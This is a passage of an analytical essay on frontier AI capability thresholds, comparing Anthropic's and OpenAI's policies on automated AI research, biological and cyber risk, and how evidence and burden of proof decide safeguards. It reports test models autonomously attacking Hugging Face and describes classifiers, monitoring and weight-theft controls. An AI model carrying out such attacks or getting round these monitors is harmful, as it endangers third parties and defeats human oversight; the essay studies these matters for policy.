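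Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little while competitors carried on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the company's safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

His account deserves some weight, since companies rarely volunteer that their risk assessments are under pressure. But it also supported a change he wanted, and he was part of the process he was judging. Anthropic's early switch to stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 is evidence against his account, but those safeguards were achievable, and a pause would have cost far more.

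Anthropic's solution, in its 2026 policy, was to drop the commitment to pause unilaterally. The policy sets out what the whole industry should do, and separately requires Anthropic to publish reports on the risk from its models and a plan for reducing it. Karnofsky argues that people will assess risk more honestly when an unwelcome finding does not automatically force the company to pause. He also thinks that staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to follow its letter and ignore its spirit, so a strict commitment can encourage gaming.

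Critics replied that the old policy was worth having because of the consequence. Some said that Anthropic employees had told them the policy would bind the company when it mattered, and that a company that drops a commitment as it begins to bind was never really committed. Karnofsky answers that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it could not back out of its commitments. He also concedes that the new form would let a less careful company publish its reports and do very little else.

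Both sides have a point, and their conflict would arise with either a bright line or an open-ended standard. A 50% line that triggered a pause would have created the same pressure, but on the choice of tasks and the effort put into elicitation. Attaching milder consequences to a finding should make the finding more honest, but it also makes it matter less. The conflict is much milder when a company can meet the requirement with serious effort, as Anthropic did with its biological filters.

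### What each failure leaves behind

Pressure can bias a judgement without anyone lying. Suppose a company acts if its evaluators put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold above 50%, and without pressure they would put it at 60%. If they treat each ambiguous result as slightly weaker evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, they may arrive at 45%. An outsider with the same evidence would find it hard to call that estimate unreasonable, and the evaluators may not realise they have lowered it.

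A slant may show up over many determinations even if no single one reveals it. Suppose independent assessors review 30 of a company's determinations and disagree with ten. If the company had no slant, about half of those disagreements should favour it. The chance that nine or more would favour it is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. But a company testing four models a year in three areas of risk would take two and a half years to make 30 determinations, and it could make a serious mistake well before then.

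Gaming a test is more likely than bending a judgement to leave evidence that outsiders can find, such as a difference between a car's emissions in the laboratory and on the road, a chip's published specifications or a footnote about new grading. But someone still has to look for it and have access. Volkswagen sold cars with its software for about six years before admitting to it, even though anyone could buy one and drive it. Few people outside an AI company can run a model before its release, and they need the company's permission.

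xAI had published both its limit and the score that exceeded it, so readers could see the breach without investigating. Under the June 2026 framework, readers could not tell whether a model that scored 71.9% would break any rule.

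## Vague wording and the cost of deciding

People may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold because the wording is vague or ambiguous, or because they are uncertain about the facts. Suppose a street sign bans large vehicles after 6 o'clock. "Large" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. A lorry is large and a motorcycle is not, but two people who agree on every measurement of a delivery van can still disagree about whether the ban covers it. "6 o'clock" is ambiguous because it could mean morning or evening. Even if everyone agrees that the sign means evening and that lorries are large, they may be uncertain whether a particular lorry broke the ban because nobody saw when it drove in.

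Better evidence reduces uncertainty but doesn't clarify a vague or ambiguous word. An author can usually remove an ambiguity with a few extra words, such as "in the evening". Vagueness is harder to deal with, because someone has to either draw a partly arbitrary line, such as a weight limit of 3.5 tonnes, or judge each van individually.

Thresholds for automated AI research have all three problems. They cover models that could do much of AI researchers' work, and so speed up AI development until other dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Anthropic has reworded its threshold several times since 2024. In November 2026 it announced that it had met the current version, one day after publishing a judgement that its newest model had not met it.

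### From a list of tasks to a doubled pace

Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold specifically for AI research. The closest was a 50% score on autonomy tasks. In October 2024, Anthropic made that score a checkpoint, which prompts further testing but does not itself trigger stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought abilities at that level called for them. It also added a threshold for AI research, which covered a model that could replace an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress.

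Anthropic defined "dramatically" with a number. It estimated that effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for algorithmic improvements, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it caused two years' worth of that growth, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35), in one year.

In March 2025, Anthropic split the junior researcher and the faster pace into separate thresholds. Its February 2026 policy rewrite described the faster pace as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities.

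Another ambiguity came up in later discussion. Suppose AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would be without them, but good ideas become harder to find at the same time, so progress is no faster than before. The July 2026 version excludes this case. Anthropic reasoned that progress will probably continue at the same pace if the two effects keep cancelling out, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. The company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

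The July text, version 3.4, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Under it, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if the pace of progress satisfies these conditions:

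- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities in aggregate to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at double the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
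- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Within a factor of five" and "at least three generations" are much more precise than "dramatically" and leave little room for dispute. "Plausible", "substantial" and "significant" are still vague, and "aggregate" does not specify how to combine a model's different abilities into one measure.

### Why doubled progress is not doubled productivity

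In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as large. Growth compounds, so two such years make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as large. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means about 81-fold growth in one year, not 18-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve far less. More productive researchers find better algorithms, but they do not give the company more chips. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of algorithmic progress to double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same argument and puts the requirement at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times.

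Researchers also need compute to try out their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR, uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour. Tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour. If AI only doubles researchers' output, algorithms improve √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast. In Anthropic's example compute and algorithms each contribute half of the growth, so overall progress speeds up by a factor of

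(1 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.2.

Cotra raises the labour requirement to about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models speed them up about 12-fold. In the simple model, that would make overall progress 2.2 times as fast, before accounting for harder ideas. None of these figures is precise, and weighting experiments differently would change them considerably. But the two meanings that Anthropic distinguished in April are clearly very different, and an employee who reports doubled productivity is describing a much smaller change than a doubled rate of progress.

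### Asking the staff about Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Until late 2025, Anthropic could use automated tests to rule out that a model had reached its research threshold. It set scores that a model would reach well before being able to replace a junior researcher, and models stayed below them. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, roughly reached those scores. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, saturated most of the tests, so they could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

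Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about Opus 4.5, mostly from among the heaviest users of its coding tool. The median respondent thought the model doubled their productivity, and the average estimate was above threefold. None thought it could completely automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job. For Opus 4.6, none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better software and tools around it.

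Anthropic concluded that neither model had crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A larger survey would have solved only part of the problem. If the 16 employees had been a random sample, their answers would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with as many as 17% of such staff believing that the model could replace a junior researcher. Asking 200 people would narrow that range but would not clarify what "replace" means. A junior researcher runs experiments, but also learns the company's habits over months, asks colleagues for help and sometimes notices that a project is not worth finishing. Two employees who have seen the model do the same work may answer differently because only one counts these other tasks as part of the job.

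People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. Afterwards the programmers believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when using them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but there is no reason to think that people have become better at estimating.

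Anthropic again relied on a survey of model use in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, their framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

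Anthropic partly avoided the question of whether a model had crossed the vaguely worded threshold by doing some of what a "yes" would have required. If a model crossed the threshold, the policy then in force required the company to set out the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own, and how it had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 along with its determination. This was a sensible response to wording that nobody could apply with confidence, but it works only for safeguards that take little enough money and effort to adopt early.

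### Two answers in two days

Later in 2026 the dispute shifted from whether a model could replace a junior researcher to whether the pace of progress had doubled. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up progress substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

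METR calculated from figures in the unredacted version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

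"Double" is a clear word, so any doubt about whether a result is 1.97 or 2 comes from uncertainty rather than vagueness. With an exact number, people who are unsure of a measurement can argue over a difference that hardly matters. It is hard to believe that a company should prepare differently at 1.97 than at 2.

Anthropic's position then changed quickly, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows by comparing versions of the company's share prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it told investors that it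 had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the pace of the whole company. In its summary of tests on an early version of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) likewise thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Under the July wording, Anthropic can meet the threshold without such a model, because the company need only "observe or expect" a doubled pace. A capability threshold normally describes what a model can do, but half of this one describes how fast a company is moving. Whether Anthropic's AI has crossed the line could therefore depend on which half someone has in mind.

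A threshold based only on benchmark scores will trigger late, because the scores show that progress has doubled only after the research that doubled it is over. Including expectations can avoid this delay, but it leaves outsiders with much less to check. The prospectus does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but Anthropic redacted these, along with other material, from METR's assessment.

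### Where the readings part

METR made the most thorough attempt so far to decide whether a company has crossed such a line. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR employees worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, or about half a year of work for one person. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

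The published part of the evidence rests mainly on one index, which combines many benchmark scores. The main estimate is that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other defensible analytical choices give different estimates.

| How to measure the pace | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including recent internal ones | 1.9 |
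| Anthropic's models, before adding the latest internal ones | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Main estimate, with non-AI causes moved into the baseline | 1.6 |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the figure of 1.7 comes from an earlier system card. Mowshowitz adds that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress didn't change apart from a single jump. So the answer depends partly on which models count towards "aggregate capabilities". METR offers two explanations for the low figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

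The table's last row follows from the wording of the baseline. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The pace has risen to 1.9 times its old level, so of the 0.9 increase, AI would account for 0.72 and other causes for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic might now be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace. Today's pace is about 1.6 times that (1.9 / 1.18).

The right baseline may not be 1.18. Anthropic has to compare its pace both with the fastest it has observed without significant help from AI and with the rate "we'd expect" without such help. The expected rate could mean an extension of the old trend, which leaves the answer at 1.9. It could also mean the rate Anthropic could achieve today with its present staff and chips but without AI, which lowers the answer to 1.6. The second reading is less natural because more staff and compute would count twice against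 a finding of doubled progress, once in the baseline and again in the condition about causes, but the text does not exclude it.

Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra's summary of the test requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and mentions no separate expected rate. Someone who read the threshold more strictly could accept all of METR's figures and still disagree. Others could dispute the evidence itself, and that disagreement would be hard to settle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with access to all of it, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

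### OpenAI's High and Critical lines

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator for Critical is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and the lagging indicator is a model that brings about a generational improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

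A critic argued in May 2026 that both indicators would trigger too late. The leading indicator requires a model that is already better at research than the best people. The lagging indicator requires "several months" at five times the 2024 pace. If that means six months, they would bring as much progress as 30 months at the 2024 pace, assuming the pace jumps to five times and stays there. Anthropic's threshold, set at twice the earlier pace, would be reached much sooner.

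The same critic objected that OpenAI leaves the key terms undefined. The vaguest is "generational improvement". OpenAI gives the step from its model o1 to o3 as an example and suggests that a fivefold speed-up would shorten that step to four weeks, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. But OpenAI announced o3 14 weeks after previewing o1 in September 2024, and released it in April 2025, 31 weeks after the preview. One fifth of the time could therefore be anything from under three weeks to over six. It is even less clear which later releases count as a generation, since companies now issue several versions a year and number them as they please.

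A further objection was that nobody can measure the pace of progress well enough to apply the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critic's conclusion that a fivefold acceleration might be lost in the measurement error seems too pessimistic. At five times the old pace, the compute would halve every 1.6 months, far outside that range. At twice the old pace, it would halve every four months, barely outside it. Measurement error is therefore a bigger problem for Anthropic's lower threshold than for OpenAI's. A threshold set early enough to be useful is harder to recognise, however it is worded.

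The critic instead proposed a bright line based on METR's measure of a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Under the proposal, OpenAI would halt once the horizon passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to produce a paper that a leading conference accepts. This threshold would be much easier to apply than "superhuman". However, it would require tasks that take skilled people around two months each, which are expensive to build and calibrate. Success on self-contained tasks might also overstate what a model contributes to a real research group, as it did with the software that maintainers would have rejected.

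### Applying the words to late 2026

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, with task length measured by how long a person would take. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

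These figures fall far short of full automation, so they do not meet Anthropic's substitution test or OpenAI's Critical line. Whether they meet High is much less clear. A mid-career engineer who failed at more than half of all tasks lasting an afternoon would not be "highly performant". But the agents can work on dozens of tasks at once and start again immediately after failing, which no engineer can do. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, more than most mid-career engineers earn, although list prices are not OpenAI's costs and spending on a tool is weak evidence of its value. The answer depends on what "equivalent" means. 46% is too low if it means work of the same quality, but the agents may already meet the threshold if it means the same total benefit to the researcher.

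OpenAI had said in September that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern". This claim does not settle the matter either, because an intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI chose both descriptions without tying them to a common scale.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first and largest stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

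Someone could argue that OpenAI has passed its Critical line by treating the fall in loss as a measure of generational improvement, since seven is more than five and early 2026 was more than several months ago. The obvious reply is that a lower loss on one body of text is not a new generation of models. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and the step from o1 to o3 came largely from training after pretraining. A model must also have caused the improvement, and more compute or better human ideas could lower the loss too. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that an AI-driven avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that it did not think one had already happened. The reply is probably right, but it depends on a meaning of "generational" that the framework does not give.

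Under Anthropic's wording, the same data would have to be judged in terms of "aggregate capabilities". A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not mean that a model's abilities improve seven times as fast, and there is no agreed way to convert one rate into the other. Cause is easier to assess under Anthropic's threshold, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the change.

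Google DeepMind's statements seem to contradict each other. In October 2026, the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the code. Google attributed one new model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

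Part of the contradiction comes from an ambiguous phrase. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps build its successors, while OpenAI uses it to mean fully automated AI research. Anyone who took the remark in OpenAI's sense would conclude that Google had crossed a threshold at which OpenAI would stop development, but Google's figures don't support that.

The rest may not be a contradiction. AI could be contributing a great deal at Google while other sources of progress weaken, so that the total pace stays the same. Anthropic excluded this case in July. A reader of the February text could have argued that such a company had met the threshold, because its progress might be twice what it would have been without AI, but under the July text it has not. This is the clearest example in the evidence from late 2026 of better wording settling a dispute before it arose. The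 new wording favours fewer safeguards, though. A company could hand over most of its research to AI and stay below the threshold for years, as long as its index kept rising at the old rate. Such a company would eventually meet a substitution test, but only after AI could do everything that its researchers do.

### Numbers or descriptions

When Anthropic replaced numerical thresholds with descriptions in October 2024, SaferAI objected that the company was asking for the public's trust instead of making commitments outsiders could verify. Two years later, the objection looks well founded. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra judged from METR's published report that the company had already met its threshold, but other readers of the report could reasonably disagree. Outsiders still cannot check the forecasts behind the announcement.

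Anthropic argues that nobody can yet name the right tests in advance. When it dropped its fixed tests in 2024, it said that they might miss emerging risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In its current policy, it still says it cannot give highly specific detail about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The record supports this. The automated tests that ruled out a model's ability to do a junior researcher's work in early 2025 were uninformative a year later. If Anthropic had bound itself to those tests, Opus 4.5 would have triggered safeguards for an ability that, as far as anyone could tell, it did not have.

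The company accepts that flexibility has a drawback, since one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It hopes to make its recommendations more specific over time, and suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder safeguards. The question may soon reach beyond company policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". To enforce such a limit, a legislature would need either a much better way to measure speed than the one that occupied METR for eleven weeks, or a regulator with the authority to make the judgement and full access to the evidence.

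The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A company can make a threshold more exact without using a list of tasks, which Anthropic is right to say ages too fast. It could name the index it will use, the models that count, the baseline period and how it will treat causes other than AI. The benchmarks in the index could change as old ones saturate, as long as the company scored some models on both the old and the new ones. Specifying these details in advance would have removed most of the disagreements over Anthropic's 1.9, but not the uncertainty. With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a threshold of 2 is not crossed if the best estimate has to exceed 2, but is crossed if the company must show that the true figure is below 2.

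## Burden of proof: what happens when nobody can tell

A policy needs an answer even when the evidence is inconclusive, as with METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic against a threshold of 2. Courts face the same problem. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that situation, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. Criminal prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while claimants in most civil cases only have to show that their claim is more likely true than not.

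A capability threshold can require safeguards once someone has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, or until someone has ruled that ability out. Suppose that showing it requires at least a 95% probability that the model has the ability, and ruling it out requires a probability below 5%. If evaluators put the probability at 40%, they have done neither. A company would then release the model without safeguards under the first rule and with them under the second.

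Either default can go with either form of threshold:

| Form | Safeguards apply once the ability is shown | Safeguards apply until the ability is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Bright-line test | Anthropic, 2023: they apply if a model succeeds on 50% of the autonomy tasks | Hypothetical: they apply to every new model until it scores below 50% on a named virology test |
| Open-ended standard | OpenAI, 2025: they apply if a model reaches High in the company's overall judgement | Anthropic, 2025: they apply unless the company has determined that a model is far enough below the threshold |

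A bright-line test still needs a burden of proof, even though a score is either above the line or below it. Whoever writes the test chooses the number, and a low number has much the same effect as requiring evidence that rules the capability out. The rule also has to cover models nobody has tested yet and results that testers don't trust.

### How sure is sure enough

The right standard of proof depends on what the safeguards cost, because they are worth applying when the expected loss without them exceeds that cost. If *L* is the average loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards and *C* is the cost of the safeguards, this means the probability *p* that the model has the dangerous ability must exceed *C* / *L*.

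Suppose *L* is $1 billion. A filter that costs $5 million is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.5%, but a halt to development that costs $500 million is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%. A company that puts *p* at 10% should therefore apply the filter and continue development. These figures are invented, but the ratio between them matters more than their size. "Cannot rule out" is thus a better trigger for a filter than for a halt.

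### Claude Opus 4: a doubt that lasted

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all its models ran under ASL-2. The policy required the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, it also required them if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

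Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold for ASL-3, but it had improved on some proxy tasks. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after that launch to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it did not yet know whether the model needed it. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards ready early and to start improving them. It had therefore largely decided to apply ASL-3 already, and the evidence on Claude Opus 4 supported that decision.

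Anthropic tested Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025. For several tests, it had decided in advance which scores would count for or against the ability.

| Test | Lines set in advance | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
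| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Threshold at 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. The uplift of 2.53 was within the range that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it too close to the line to rule the ability out. That was reasonable with such small groups, since the uplift would have been about 2.9 if the people without a model had averaged 22%.

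The rest of the evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned Opus 4 and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors too. Anthropic concluded that it could not clearly rule out the need for ASL-3, though it was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4.

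Sonnet 4 is the more awkward case because its virology scores fell between the two lines, where Anthropic's own method called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the upper line, the one for ruling the ability in, and released it under ASL-2. The lower uplift and the specialists' opinion support that decision. But a score below that line means only that nobody has shown the ability, and a policy that requires ruling the ability out should use the lower line.

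The ASL-3 safeguards were substantial. Separate models called classifiers monitored users' questions and the main model's answers, and blocked a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and could exempt vetted customers from them. It also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, mainly by sophisticated attackers without state backing. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. With this limit, a thief would need a long time to copy out the weights because they are so large, which gives staff a chance to notice.

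Anthropic kept testing Opus 4 and was prepared to remove the safeguards if the model turned out not to need them. Nine months later, in February 2026, the company was still in its "zone of ambiguity". By then it had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the doubt about Opus 4 had outlasted its time as Anthropic's best model. Anthropic found in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a novice, but Opus 4 was much weaker, so that finding does not settle whether it needed the safeguards.

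### GPT-6 Astra: a doubt that ended in 25 days

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is also an open-ended standard. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A hardened system is one with extra protection against attack. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

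A model at this level triggers the same halt to development as one at the Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also requires safeguards during development for models that "are forecasted to reach" Critical, so the company may not wait for proof. But forecasting that a model will reach Critical is a stronger claim than being unable to rule it out, and the framework doesn't make clear whether a model that only might be Critical triggers the halt.

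The doubt about Astra arose at a bad time for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models the company was testing had planned and carried out an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded to the attack by pausing some of the training of Astra and other models for two weeks. It would have done so whatever the threshold required.

In early August, a few days of internal tests suggested that Astra was much better than earlier models at programming and cybersecurity. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and announced this the next day. It paused work that fell short of its new requirements, moved Astra into isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.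 According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads and the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a small-scale version of the "until ruled out" default. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

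OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 1 September, it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached that threshold, but in mid-August it still described the update as future work.

### What settled it

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, even at its lowest effort setting. This was weak evidence, because the flaws were public and the model might have learned about them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor,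 GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws.

The strongest evidence came from experts who gave Astra a widely used web browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened, and asked it to break into both on its own. The experts could supervise for safety and check results but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of the software.

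Outside testing gave more mixed results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber ability, gave Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

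So OpenAI still had to use judgement. Its experts had shown the ability on two hardened targets, and the threshold requires "many". Generalising from two systems to many was a cautious reading, and a company that wanted to avoid a finding of Critical could have cited Irregular's results instead. By September, OpenAI also had less reason to avoid that finding, because it had already built the safeguards the finding would require and no longer faced a long delay.

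The release terms did have a downside for users. Anyone with access to Astra could use it for ordinary work, but only a small group of testers initially got its most advanced cyber abilities. Vetted defenders were to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security staff often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable before others will fix it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of these proof tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

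### Why the two cases differed

Different companies ran the two assessments more than a year apart, so many things could explain why one took so much longer. Astra's biology results help narrow this down. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology only as a precaution. The model exceeded the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, but two of those tests may be saturated, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory studies could change its conclusion. OpenAI assessed the same model in both subjects at the same time and could settle the question only in cybersecurity, so the subject seems to matter more than the company.

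Cyber abilities differ from biological ones mainly in that evaluators can demonstrate them directly and safely. They can attack real software on an isolated machine and usually see clearly whether the attack has worked. Reporting the flaw afterwards also makes the software safer. Evaluators cannot test biological weapons this way, and even the 2025 laboratory trial with a harmless virus took eight weeks.

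The thresholds also differ in what evaluators have to show. OpenAI's cyber threshold is about what a model can do alone, and one good demonstration can be strong evidence of that. Both companies' biological thresholds are about how much a model helps people. To measure that, evaluators need a comparison group, and people vary so much that small trials give imprecise results.

However, a direct test of cybersecurity ability resolves doubt quickly only when the model succeeds. Astra's first success against the browser took 29 hours, so a test that stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Even after a week of failures, evaluators would have had reason to doubt that they had elicited the model's full ability.

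### Whether the default matters more than the form

These cases suggest an argument that companies should worry less about whether a threshold is a test or a description, and more about what happens when nobody can tell. It has four premises:

1. Near a threshold, the evidence often fails to settle whether a model has crossed it.
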